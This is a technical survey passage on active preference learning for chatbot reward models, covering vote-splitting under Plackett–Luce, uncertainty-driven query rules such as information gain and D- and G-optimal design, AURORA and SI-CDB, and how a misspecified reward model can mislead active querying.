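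Each extra word in the list added about 0.6 seconds to picking and 4.4 seconds to ranking. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues estimated that picking taught the learner most per second with three words, while ranking kept improving up to ten, the longest list they considered. Choosing questions by estimated learning per second cut total learning time by more than 57% compared with labelling.

These results depend on the interface and the material. According to the fitted times, ranking two words took 8.5 seconds and picking one of two took 5.3, although the ranking question also collected a label for both words. When the researchers assumed different answering times, picking from two words was best. The study used single words, which are quick to read, and did not test replies of several paragraphs, where reading may take up most of the time.

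### The red bus and the blue bus

Ranking and best-of questions can make a reward function wrong in a way that pairs cannot. In the standard example from economics, commuters can take a car, a red bus or a blue bus. Half prefer the car, and the other half prefer a bus but don't care about its colour. When offered all three, 1/2 choose the car, 1/4 the red bus and 1/4 the blue bus.

Plackett–Luce can match these shares exactly by making e^(r) twice as large for the car as for each bus. It then predicts that the car would beat the red bus alone 67% of the time. The true figure is 50%, because everyone who chose the blue bus would switch to the red one. The model's reward for each bus is too low relative to the car's because the two buses split their supporters' votes.

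*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that a chatbot's reward model can rank replies in the wrong order when it is fitted to people's choices from a list. Suppose 60% of people prefer detailed replies and 40% prefer short ones, and the list contains two equally good detailed replies and one short one. Each detailed reply gets 30% of the choices and the short one gets 40%, so the short reply receives the highest fitted reward. In a direct comparison, it would lose to either detailed reply by 60% to 40%.

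They tested this with the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also stood in for the annotators and was told to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one otherwise. When each training question contained one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing. The test used a single prompt, although Xu and colleagues say others gave similar results.

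The problem arises when the kind of answer most people prefer is also the kind the model produces most often. In one of their simulations, 60% of people preferred one type of message, and the initial language model produced that type 80% of the time. With enough data, training on pairs led the model to produce the majority's type consistently, while training on larger sets led it to produce the minority's. Active querying could make this worse, because a learner that fills its lists with the options that look best may well show several similar ones together.

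Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments could not have revealed this fault, because they drew answers from the Plackett–Luce model itself. Nor could Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' experiments, which drew a separate score for each word, so similar words did not share supporters.

### What a designer can do

The simplest way to prevent vote splitting is to ask about pairs, since there is no third option to split the vote. But copies of an option can still shift the fitted reward by changing the Borda scores.

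If the developer has already collected answers about longer lists, Xu and colleagues suggest splitting them into pairs, though they warn that this may have its own flaws. Whether it works depends on what people reported. The results for the bus example are below.

| What people report | How the learner fits it | Predicted chance that the car beats the red bus |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite only | Plackett–Luce | 67% |
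| Favourite only | Split into pairs | 67% |
| Full ranking | Plackett–Luce | 44% |
| Full ranking | Split into pairs | 50% |

Splitting does not help when people give only their favourite, because their answers don't show whether the blue bus's supporters prefer the red bus or the car. Full rankings do. Half the commuters put the car first and the other half put it last, behind both buses, so the car is above the red bus in exactly half the rankings. Fitting Plackett–Luce directly to the same rankings errs in the other direction, underrating the car. The model treats each ranking as a series of choices, and the car wins one choice in half the rankings but loses two in the other half. The learner does better here by splitting the rankings, because the joint structure that splitting discards is misleading.

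The developer can also remove near-duplicates from each list before anyone sees it. This is easy with two buses of different colours, but harder with replies that share a style and differ in content, as GPT-4's answers did. Or the developer can use a choice model that allows for similar options, such as the nested logit, which groups them. Saha lists this among the extensions not yet worked out for contextual preference learning.

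The developer can run a small experiment to check whether any of this is necessary. Some people see two options on their own, others see the same two in a longer list, and the developer compares the odds of choosing one over the other. Under Plackett–Luce the odds should be the same, apart from chance variation. In the bus example they would change from 1:1 to 2:1. Formal tests of the pairwise model (covered in a later section) would miss this change, because the commuters' choices between any two options fit Bradley–Terry perfectly.

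## Choosing comparisons by the model's uncertainty

A pool of 1,000 replies contains 499,500 pairs, so a learner that asks only about pairs still has many to choose from. Uncertainty-driven rules choose among them using a fitted reward function, usually a Bradley–Terry one, but differ in how they define uncertainty.

Suppose the answers so far leave two reward functions equally likely. For each pair of options, the table shows the probability that the first option wins under each function, then the average and standard deviation ("spread") of those two probabilities. The last column shows how much the learner can expect to learn from the answer, using the formula below.

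| Pair | Function 1 | Function 2 | Average | Spread | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0 bits |
| Unfamiliar | 90% | 20% | 55% | 35 points | 0.40 bits |
| Mild doubt | 66% | 36% | 51% | 15 points | 0.07 bits |
| Clear favourite | 99% | 72% | 85.5% | 13.5 points | 0.13 bits |

### Nearest to 50%

The simplest rule takes the best-fitting reward function, r̂, and selects the pair with the smallest estimated gap:

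choose a and b to minimise |r̂(x, a) − r̂(x, b)|

One method is to ask people to compare the pair the model is most uncertain about, which is the pair whose predicted win rate is nearest to 50%. *CoAct* (2026) describes a version of this method for language models and credits it to Muldrew and colleagues.

If we use the table's average in place of the fitted model's prediction, the rule selects the near tie. But both functions predict 50% there because the person finds the two options equally good, so the answer can't help the learner choose between the functions, however often it asks the question. The unfamiliar pair's average is near 50% because the two functions contradict each other. If the person prefers the first option in that pair, the probability of function 1 rises from 50% to 82%.

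Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, say the problem arises when a learner doesn't separate the model's uncertainty from noise in the answers. They cite toy demonstrations in which a learner kept asking about cases near the boundary or in especially noisy regions.

The rule also relies entirely on r̂. If r̂ wrongly predicts 95% for some pair, the learner will rarely query that pair and may never detect the mistake.

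### Disagreement within an ensemble

To find out where the model is unsure, the learner can train several reward models on the same answers, each from a different random starting point. It then selects the pair on which their predictions vary most:

choose a and b to maximise the variance of P₁(a beats b), …, P_K(a beats b)

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) calls this the most common uncertainty-based rule. The rule selects the unfamiliar pair rather than the near tie, where the spread is zero.

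The variance should be computed from the models' predictions or reward gaps, not from the rewards themselves. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so two models can agree about every comparison while one gives much higher rewards than the other. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, therefore adds a penalty during training that keeps each model's rewards centred on zero.

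Variance is also a crude measure of how informative an answer can be. It ranks the mild doubt above the clear favourite, although the latter offers about twice as much information. A loss for the favourite would be 28 times as likely under function 2 as under function 1, so it would almost rule out function 1.

Disagreement reveals only the errors that the models don't share. If all of them lack a feature that people care about, they may agree on a wrong answer.

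### Expected information gain

Houlsby and colleagues' rule, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), measures directly how much the learner can expect to find out. The learner keeps a probability for each reward function and updates these probabilities after every answer. It selects the pair with the largest

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each function's prediction)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, or unpredictability, of an answer in bits. The first term is high when the learner can't predict the answer. The second is high when the answer would be unpredictable even to someone who knew the true reward function. For the unfamiliar pair, the first term is H(0.55) = 0.99. The second is the average of H(0.9) = 0.47 and H(0.2) = 0.72, which is 0.60, so the gain is 0.40 bits. For the near tie, both terms are 1 and the gain is zero.

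The same quantity is also the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty about the reward function. Computing it this way would require updating the model for every possible answer to every candidate pair. Houlsby and colleagues avoid this by computing it from the unpredictability of answers, which requires only the current model. Finding the best set of questions all at once is computationally intractable in general, so the learner picks them one at a time.

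They also apply the rule to a Gaussian process, a flexible model that puts probabilities on smooth functions instead of only linear ones. For each pair, the reward gap then has an approximate bell-curve distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. With the bell-curve link Φ in place of the logistic, the gain is approximately

H(Φ(μ/√(s² + 1))) − C exp(−μ²/(2(s² + C²))) / √(s² + C²), where C = √(π ln 2 / 2) ≈ 1.04

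If the gap is certain to be zero (μ = 0, s = 0), the gain is zero. If the expected gap is zero but the actual gap is uncertain (μ = 0, s = 2), the gain is 0.54 bits. If the uncertainty is the same but the expected gap is large (μ = 6, s = 2), the gain is only about 0.02 bits, because the answer is nearly certain whatever the exact gap.

Information gain tends to produce questions that people find easy. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) explains that, for robots, the rule favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared it with volume removal, an earlier rule designed to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible with each answer. The tests included both simulated and real users, and each real user answered 15 questions chosen by each rule. Information gain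 led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

One drawback is that the rule gives equal weight to all information about the reward function. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that much of this information may be irrelevant to the predictions that matter. For example, a learner could use its questions to learn how people judge poems when the chatbot only answers questions about tax.

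Both terms of the formula come from the model. The second depends on the assumed noise in people's answers, and that assumption may be too simple. People may attend to only some of the features, so *Asking Smarter Questions* lets each feature's influence vary from question to question. If the class contains no correct reward function, the gain measures progress towards choosing among wrong ones.

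### D-optimal and G-optimal design

Statisticians have long planned experiments by asking which measurements would determine a model most precisely. For a linear reward function, let z be the list of differences between two options' features, and let p be the chance that the first option wins. Liu and colleagues give the Fisher information from one comparison as

p(1 − p) z zᵀ

Summing this over all the questions asked gives a matrix M. The variance of the estimated reward gap for any pair is then approximately zᵀM⁻¹z, which is small when the learner has asked many questions involving the same features.

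- D-optimal design chooses questions to maximise the determinant of M. This makes the region that probably contains the true weights as small as possible.
- G-optimal design chooses questions to minimise the largest value of zᵀM⁻¹z over all pairs, so that no reward gap remains very uncertain.

Suppose there are two features, the options in each pair differ by one unit in just one feature, and the learner can ask 100 questions. If we ignore the factor p(1 − p) for now, asking 90 questions about the first feature and 10 about the second gives a determinant of 900 and a largest variance of 1/10. An even split gives a determinant of 2,500 and a largest variance of 1/50, which are the best possible values.

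The two designs agree here because of a 1960 theorem by Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that a D-optimal mix of questions also reduces the largest variance to d, the number of features, when M is averaged over the questions. With n questions this comes to d/n, or 2/100 in the example. The G-optimal criterion is hard to optimise directly, so *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) computes a D-optimal design instead. Dope, a method by Mukherjee and colleagues for choosing which lists people should rank, also uses D-optimality to measure coverage.

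The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even contest and about 0.01 for one that the favourite wins 99% of the time, so the lopsided contest provides about a twenty-fifth as much information. But p depends on the true rewards, which the learner doesn't know yet. A developer who leaves the factor out can plan every question in advance. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) argues that such designs are not guaranteed to be optimal, and instead estimates the factor from the answers so far.

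Both designs assume that the features and the link function are correct. The variance formula depends on which questions the learner has asked and how close it expects the contests to be, but not on how well the model fits the answers, so the calculated variance shrinks even if the features leave out something important. Liu and colleagues add that when the reward model is a deep network, these designs rely on local approximations whose quality researchers haven't fully studied.

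### Whether the interval crosses zero

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D- and G-optimal designs use questions on pairs whose winner is already clear. Suppose the confidence interval for the reward gap runs from 1 to 5 for one pair and from −0.4 to 0.6 for another. A G-optimal design gives the first pair priority because its interval is four times as wide. But every value in that interval is positive, so the learner already knows which option people prefer. The second interval contains zero, so people might prefer either option in that pair.

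This argument assumes that the aim is to predict the preferred option in every pair, and that the size of the gap doesn't matter. Let w be the true weights, so that a pair's reward gap is zᵀw, and let λ be the share of questions that go to each pair. The two objectives are:

| Design | Choose λ to minimise the largest value, over all pairs, of |
|---|---|
| G-optimal | √(zᵀV⁻¹z), where V is the average of z zᵀ under λ |
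| Zhao and Jun | √(zᵀH⁻¹z) divided by the absolute value of zᵀw, where H is the average of p(1 − p) z zᵀ under λ |

Dividing by the size of the gap means that close pairs need more precise estimates than lopsided ones. Since the learner doesn't know w, Zhao and Jun's main algorithm works in rounds. It starts with a G-optimal design and fits the weights. In each later round, it computes a new design for the pairs whose winner is still in doubt, collects answers, and drops the pairs whose estimated gap is clearly different from zero. At the end, it asks people all the selected questions again and fits the final model only to the new answers, because the confidence formula is valid only if the choice of questions doesn't depend on the answers used for the fit.

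They also propose a much simpler greedy rule. Let D(z) be half the width of a pair's confidence interval. The learner selects the pair with the largest

D(z) − |estimated gap|

The score is positive only if the interval contains zero. For the interval from 1 to 5, it is 2 − 3 = −1, and for the interval from −0.4 to 0.6, it is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The rule favours wide intervals, as G-optimal design does, and close contests, as the nearest-to-50% rule does.

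To show how many questions this can save, Zhao and Jun consider d pairs that each depend on a different feature. One pair has a small reward gap, ε, and the others all have a gap of 1. A learner that always picks the widest interval asks about all the pairs almost equally often, and needs on the order of d/ε² questions. The greedy rule stops asking about the easy pairs early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these come to 10,000 and 200 questions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

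Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. They fitted a linear reward to features from a small language model, Gemma 2, asked for 50 labels at a time, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The greedy rule predicted unseen preferences more accurately than random selection and four other active methods. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little. The nearest-to-50% rule started slowly but eventually came close to the greedy rule's accuracy. Because the labels came from real people, a linear reward might not have fit them.

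They also used the fitted rewards to pick the best of eight new replies to each prompt, and scored the picks with two larger reward models. On average the greedy rule did better than every alternative, although its lead over D-optimal design was small and some confidence intervals included no difference.

A synthetic test of the round-based algorithm exposed another weakness of the nearest-to-50% rule. In 40 of the 100 pairs, the two options were closely matched and differed in similar ways from pair to pair. The rule mostly selected these pairs and collected very little data on the other features, so it identified the winner for far fewer pairs than any other method did.

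Zhao and Jun's guarantees require a realizable model and no exact ties. The general guarantee covers only the round-based algorithm. The greedy rule never asks its questions again from scratch, so its confidence intervals are less reliable. Both methods stop asking about a pair once its interval excludes zero, which is a mistake if a misspecified model has put the interval in the wrong place.

### AURORA: asking only when the best option is in doubt

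A learner that only has to show good options doesn't need to predict every preference correctly. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm for this case, AURORA, which minimises regret and decides in each round whether to ask a question.

AURORA uses a class of preference functions. Each function f gives a number f(x, a, b) between −1 and 1, which is positive if option a is better than b in context x. A difference in rewards, r(x, a) − r(x, b), is one example. Each round has five steps:

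1. See the context.
2. Compute the version space, the functions in the class that are still consistent with the answers so far. A function f stays in if the sum of (f − f_s)² over the earlier questions is at most β, where f_s is the prediction that the learner made for question s.
3. Find the best option according to each remaining function. Together these form the set of candidates.
4. If there is only one candidate, show it in both positions and ask nothing.
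5. If there are several, show two of them, ask which is better, and update the predictions.

In step 5, the learner at first draws both options uniformly from the candidates. Once its estimate of the accumulated regret passes a threshold, it shifts towards options it predicts to be good, but still sometimes tries the others.

The remaining functions can differ a great deal without triggering a question. If one scores reply A slightly above B and another scores it far above B, A is still the only candidate. G-optimal design might pick this pair because the gap is so uncertain.

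Let A be the number of options, T the number of rounds, and Δ the smallest margin by which the best option beats any other in any context. Let d be the eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of questions in a row that can each reveal something the earlier answers left open. For linear functions, it grows with the number of features. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, AURORA's results are at most of the order of

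regret: the smaller of √(ATβ) and A²β²d/Δ

questions: the smaller of T and A³β³d²/Δ²

If the best option is always clearly best, the second limit in each line applies in the long run, and both regret and questions grow only logarithmically with T. Sekhari and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve much on how these limits depend on Δ and T. For short runs, however, the limit on questions may be too high to be useful. With five options, d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, the formula gives 1.25 million questions even before multiplying by β³. The researchers leave practical implementations to future work.

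AURORA relies on the function class more heavily than the other rules do. Sekhari and colleagues assume that the class contains the true preference function and that every function in it is transitive, so if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c. Transitivity guarantees that each function has a best option, but it rules out circular preferences. AURORA stops asking when only one candidate for the best option remains, and that candidate must be right if the true function is still in the version space. If the true function was never in the class, the remaining functions may all favour the same wrong option, and the learner will then stop collecting the answers that could correct it.

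### Saturation and the choice of opponent

A learner that queries people can still gain little information if it pairs a reply with a much weaker one. Suppose one reward function puts the gap between two replies at 6 and another puts it at 10. The better reply would win 99.75% of the time under the first and 99.995% under the second. Almost every answer will be the same under both, so the expected information gain is only about 0.001 bits. Researchers call this saturation, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large gaps.

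The slope of the curve is p(1 − p), the same factor as in the Fisher information. If rewards lie between −B and B, the gap between two rewards can be as large as 2B, and the slope there is about e^(−2B). For B = 5, one divided by the slope is about 22,000. Many earlier guarantees for contextual duelling bandits multiply the main part of the regret by a factor like this.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, published an algorithm in September 2026, SI-CDB, that removes the factor from the main term. In each round it does the following:

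1. Fit the reward function r₁ that makes the answers so far most probable, and pick the option a with the highest r₁.
2. Collect every reward function in the class that fits the answers almost as well as r₁.
3. Choose the opponent b and a function r from this set that together maximise 2r(x, b) − r₁(x, b) − 2r(x, a).

Apart from a constant, the expression in step 3 equals

r₁(x, b) + 2 × (gap between a and b under r₁ − gap between a and b under r)

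The first part favours an opponent that already looks good. The second favours one that might be closer to a than it looks. Suppose a has an estimated reward of 3:

| Opponent | Estimated reward | Estimated gap | Smallest plausible gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rival | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| Weak option | −4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| a itself | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The gap to the weak option is much more uncertain, but the weak option would lose 98% of the time even on the most favourable estimate, so the algorithm picks the strong rival.

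The proof by Zhang and colleagues depends on measuring regret by how far both options fall short of the best one. If both are nearly as good as the best option, they must be close in value, so comparing them is informative. If only one had to be good, the learner could pair it with a much worse option and learn less from the comparison.

For linear rewards with d features, the regret over T rounds is at most of the order of

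d√(BT) + d²B²/[σ′(2B)]²

ignoring logarithmic factors, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. The exponential factor survives in the second term, which barely grows with T. That term can still be enormous. With ten features and B = 5, it is the larger of the two until about 3 × 10²¹ rounds, constants and logarithms aside. The theorem therefore supports the way of choosing opponents mainly in principle, although the algorithm may do much better than its guarantee. Each round also requires a search over all options and all plausible reward functions, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge can be slow.

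The class of reward functions may be non-linear, but it must contain the true one, and the Bradley–Terry link must be correct. The link matters a lot because it determines which reward gaps are too large for a comparison to be informative.

### Approximations for neural reward models

Most of these rules need a set of plausible reward functions. For a linear model, the matrix M provides one with little computation. A neural network has too many parameters for an exact calculation, so researchers use approximations. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses an epistemic neural network, which represents a distribution over reward functions instead of a single one.

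*RewardUQ* compares four other methods:

- an ensemble of small networks that share one fixed language model
- an ensemble of lightweight adjustments to the language model itself
- a single model in which random parts are switched off to produce varying predictions
- a linear reward on top of fixed features, with uncertainty √(zᵀM⁻¹z), where z is now the features of a single reply

None of the methods was best throughout. The language model's size and earlier training mattered more than the method. The two methods with fixed features did much better when the language model had already been trained to judge replies. The comparison measured accuracy and calibration on existing datasets, but did not test how well each method chooses questions.

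Zhou and Biyik simplify the problem by tracking uncertainty along only a few directions in the network's parameter space. Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains the network briefly on a small set of comparisons and records how its parameters change. It extracts 200 main directions from these changes and maintains a bell-curve distribution over movements along them. An extended Kalman filter updates the distribution after each answer without revisiting earlier ones. The learner then draws 100 reward functions from the distribution and uses them to compute the information gain of each candidate pair.

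They tested it on 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking and navigating a maze, with 60 questions per task. PreferenceEKF predicted preferences as well as or better than four alternatives, and trained about five times as fast as an ensemble. The researchers also tried three rules for choosing questions (information gain, predictive entropy and ensemble disagreement) with all five methods. Only information gain always did at least as well as random querying.

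The networks were small, with two layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach would work for the largest models. In the main tests, they sampled the answers from the Bradley–Terry formula, so the link function was correct by construction. When they used labels from crowdworkers instead, none of the five methods predicted preferences well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between annotators, which a distribution with a single peak can't represent.

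## How a misspecified model misleads uncertainty-driven querying

An uncertainty-driven learner uses its reward model to interpret the answers it already has and to choose the next question. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that a wrong model can therefore lead the learner both to misinterpret people's answers and to choose questions that hide the model's error. A learner that queries at random may still misinterpret the answers, but its model doesn't influence which questions it asks.

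Pukdee and colleagues proved that the rewards a misspecified model learns depend on which questions people answer. The developer decides the mix of questions in advance when querying is random, but in uncertainty-driven querying the mix depends on the model's own predictions, including the wrong ones.

### The mix of questions can decide the winner

In the earlier table, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, but B has the highest Borda score. Bradley–Terry rewards can fit a set of win rates only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of pairs (*Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, 2026). Here the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A add up to 2.20, so no Bradley–Terry rewards fit all three win rates.

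Suppose the learner collects a very large number of answers, and let n(AB), n(AC) and n(BC) be the number for each pair. At the best fit, as in the earlier proof about Borda scores, the number of wins that the model predicts for each option equals the number it actually gets. For A and B, this gives

n(AB) σ(r(A) − r(B)) + n(AC) σ(r(A) − r(C)) = 0.6 n(AB) + 0.6 n(AC)

n(AB) σ(r(B) − r(A)) + n(BC) σ(r(B) − r(C)) = 0.4 n(AB) + 0.9 n(BC)

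Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) use equations of the same form, with a weight for each pair, in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*. They note that the weights don't affect the solution when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Here the model doesn't hold, so the weights do affect the solution.

Let the learner ask about A against B w times as often as about each of the other two pairs. To find the point at which the winner changes, suppose that A and B have equal rewards. The model then gives each of them a 50% chance against the other and the same chance, s, against C. Dividing both equations by the number of questions about each of the other pairs gives

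0.5w + s = 0.6w + 0.6, so s = 0.6 + 0.1w

0.5w + s = 0.4w + 0.9, so s = 0.9 − 0.1w

Both can be true only if w = 1.5, which makes s 75%. Below that point, B has the higher reward because its heavy wins over C count for more, and above it, A does because its direct wins over B count for more.

| How often A meets B, relative to each other pair | Share of all questions | Predicted chance that A beats B | Ranked first |
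|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 33% | 46% | B |
| 1.5 times | 43% | 50% | A and B tie |
| Twice | 50% | 52% | A |
| 10 times | 83% | 58% | A |

Two learners with the same reward model, questioning the same people, can therefore disagree about which option is best because they use different query rules. If each option has its own reward, a D-optimal design that leaves out the factor p(1 − p) queries all three pairs equally often, and B comes first. Suppose instead that the learner uses the nearest-to-50% rule, starting with equal numbers of answers for each pair. The model predicts a fairly close contest between A and B, and predicts that each of them beats C more than 70% of the time. These predictions never change enough to make another pair look closer, so the rule keeps querying A and B, and A comes first.

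Someone who wants the Condorcet winner might prefer the second result, but the nearest-to-50% rule does not search for one. It concentrates on A and B only because the model predicts a close contest between them.

Less extreme rules can also change the winner. Roy and colleagues choose each pair with probability proportional to p(1 − p), which favours close pairs without ignoring the others. With the true win rates, the two pairs that include A would each get 42% of the questions, and B against C would get 16%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to those answers puts A first, with a predicted 51% chance of beating B.

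Roy and colleagues avoid this problem by separating the two uses of the model. They estimate each pair's win rate, then fit the rewards using weights that the developer fixed in advance. With equal weights, B comes first however often the learner asked about each pair. The developer chooses the weights deliberately, but different weights can still produce a different winner.

Random querying also needs a distribution of questions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that if a chatbot supplies the replies that people compare, the fitted rewards follow a Borda score that weights each opponent by how often the chatbot produces it. In this example, B comes first if C makes up more than a quarter of the replies, and A comes first if C makes up less. A developer who queries at random can at least choose a distribution that reflects how people will use the system.

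Leaving out a pair can hide the misfit. If the learner never queries A against C, the comparisons form no closed loop, and Bradley–Terry rewards match the other two win rates exactly.

### A learner that never asks where it is wrong

A query rule can also leave out a pair or a context even when nobody chose to exclude it. Suppose a chatbot can reply in two styles, A and B, and the learner knows only each user's level of experience with the subject, x, which is 0 for beginners, 1 for intermediate users and 2 for experts. Beginners and experts prefer A 80% of the time, but intermediate users prefer it only 30% of the time.

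The learner assumes that the log-odds of A beating B follow a straight line:

log-odds = α + βx

The true log-odds are 1.39, −0.85 and 1.39, so no straight line fits. The model is misspecified because it has no term that lets the preference fall and then rise.

Let λ₀, λ₁ and λ₂ be the shares of questions that go to the three groups. For this model, the determinant that a D-optimal design maximises (again leaving out p(1 − p)) is

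λ₀λ₁ + λ₁λ₂ + 4λ₀λ₂

The last term has a factor of 4 because beginners and experts are twice as far apart on the scale as neighbouring groups, and the formula squares the distance. The determinant reaches its maximum of 1 when half the questions go to beginners, half go to experts and none go to intermediate users. An equal split between the three groups gives 0.67. Skipping intermediate users is sensible if the true relationship is a straight line, because measurements at the two ends determine a line most precisely.

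The learner then finds that A wins 80% of the time at both ends, so it fits a flat line and predicts 80% for intermediate users too. It calculates a variance for that prediction that is half the variance at each end, so it is most confident about the one group it has never asked. The table shows how the 95% interval for intermediate users narrows as answers accumulate.

| Answers collected | Calculated interval for x = 1 | True win rate |
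|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 77% to 82% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 79% to 81% | 30% |

Each new answer makes the learner more confident in a prediction that is 50 percentage points too high. Checking the model against the collected answers would not reveal the error, because the model fits them perfectly. A G-optimal design chooses the same questions. Once the learner has this fit, expected information gain would also favour beginners and experts, because the model predicts the same win rate for everyone and is least certain about those two groups. An ensemble of straight-line models would agree closely about intermediate users, so disagreement among them would not reveal the error either.

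If the learner instead divides its questions equally among the three groups, the best-fitting line is still flat but lies at 63%, the average of the three win rates. The error for intermediate users falls from 50 points to 33, but the predictions for beginners and experts, which were correct before, are now 17 points too low. Both models predict that intermediate users prefer A, so a chatbot relying on either would give most of those users the style they like less.

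With 100 answers from each group, A wins about 30 of the comparisons by intermediate users, while the model predicts 63. Chance variation in a count like this is only about 5, so a developer who compares the predictions with the answers will see that something is wrong. The developer could then add a term for x², which would let the model fit all three groups exactly. A learner that only refits the straight line would not make this correction.

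The harm the D-optimal design does depends on who uses the chatbot. If the three groups are equally common, its average squared error is 0.083, compared with 0.056 for equal querying. If only one user in 100 is intermediate, the D-optimal design predicts better, with an error of about 0.003 compared with about 0.029. The fault stays hidden in both cases, but in the second it affects few people.

### Earlier work on wrong models

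*Active Learning for Misspecified Models* (Sugiyama, 2005) describes active learning as a case of covariate shift, which means that the inputs a model is trained on have a different distribution from those it is used on. This shift can bias a misspecified model, though not a correct one.

He demonstrated this by fitting quadratic curves to 100 noisy measurements. The true curve was 1 − x + x² plus a cubic term of varying size, which the model could not represent. The standard active method set how widely to spread the measurements as if the model were correct. The passive method drew the measurement points from the same distribution as the test inputs. The table gives the average error, multiplied by 1,000.

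| Size of the cubic term | Passive | Standard active |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct model) | 2.60 | 1.34 |
| 0.04 | 2.62 | 3.27 |
| 0.5 | 6.87 | 303 |

With a correct model, active selection halved the error. A cubic term of 0.04 was enough to remove the advantage, although the curve looked almost the same. With the largest cubic term, active selection's error was 44 times that of passive selection and varied greatly from run to run. Results were less extreme on eight more realistic datasets, where the standard method was no better than passive selection on five.

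Sugiyama proposed weighting each measurement by how common such inputs are in use, divided by how often the learner selects them. Active selection designed for these weights had a lower error than passive selection in all three rows of the table and on all eight datasets. When the model was correct, however, its error was higher than that of the standard active method (1.99 against 1.34). Weighting also requires some data from every region, so it could not help the D-optimal learner in the chatbot example, which has no answers from intermediate users.

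Bach (2006), in *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models*, extended the analysis to a family of models that includes logistic regression, and therefore Bradley–Terry models with linear rewards. He showed that the fitted parameters generally converge to different values depending on where the learner samples, unless the model is correct or the learner weights the samples as Sugiyama did. Such weighting can make the estimates very variable.

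Bach also ran simulations in which a learner sorted points on a plane into two or three classes, using up to 100 labels. Three common active rules did worse than random selection and converged to the wrong fit. One of them was maximum uncertainty, which for two classes is the nearest-to-50% rule. He calculated that labelling points along part of the line where the model predicts 50% would be expected to make its predictions worse.

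His own algorithm, which accounts for misspecification when it chooses points and weights, did better than random selection. Active selection can therefore help even when the model is wrong, though the usual selection rules may not. The simulations covered only small synthetic problems, with results averaged over 10 runs. Neither Bach nor Sugiyama used preference data.

### Three parts of the error

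Tang and colleagues separate the damage that a wrong model does from the damage that the choice of questions does. Their formula uses three functions:

- f\*, the true function
- f̄, the function in the assumed class that predicts best in use
- f̂, the function that the learner has fitted

Averaged over the inputs that the learner will meet in use, the squared error is

average of (f̂ − f\*)² = average of (f̄ − f\*)² + average of (f̂ − f̄)² + 2 × average of (f̄ − f\*)(f̂ − f̄)

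The first term is misspecification bias, the error that would remain even with the best function in the class, so no choice of questions can reduce it. The second is estimation error, the distance between the learner's function and that best one. The third is the interaction between the two errors, which increases the total when they tend to point in the same direction and reduces it when they partly cancel. If the model is correct, only estimation error remains.

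The formula applies to the D-optimal learner in the chatbot example. If the three groups are equally common, the best function in the class predicts 63% for everyone, while the learner predicts 80%.

| Group | Misspecification bias | Estimation error | Interaction | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 0.028 | 0.028 | −0.056 | 0 |
| Intermediate | 0.111 | 0.028 | 0.111 | 0.250 |
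| Experts | 0.028 | 0.028 | −0.056 | 0 |
| Average | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0 | 0.083 |

The two errors cancel exactly for beginners and experts but reinforce each other for intermediate users, for whom the learner predicts 80%, the best available function would predict 63%, and the true figure is 30%. The interaction happens to average zero here, but the estimation error remains. More answers would ordinarily make that error disappear, but here it stays at 0.028 however many the learner collects, because the answers come from the wrong mix of people.

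Tang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error. It multiplies the effect of misspecification by the largest ratio of any input's frequency in use to its frequency in the learner's data. If an input is ten times as common in use as in the learner's data, the limit is at least ten times as high as with matching distributions, other things being equal. For intermediate users the ratio is infinite, so there is no guarantee.

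### The R-IDeA query rule

Tang and colleagues use this analysis to build a query rule called R-IDeA (for representative, informative and de-amplifying). It selects the question q with the highest product of three scores:

information gain(q) × [1 − λ × D(past questions and q) / D(past questions)] × σ((|f̂(q) − g(q)| − τ)/κ)

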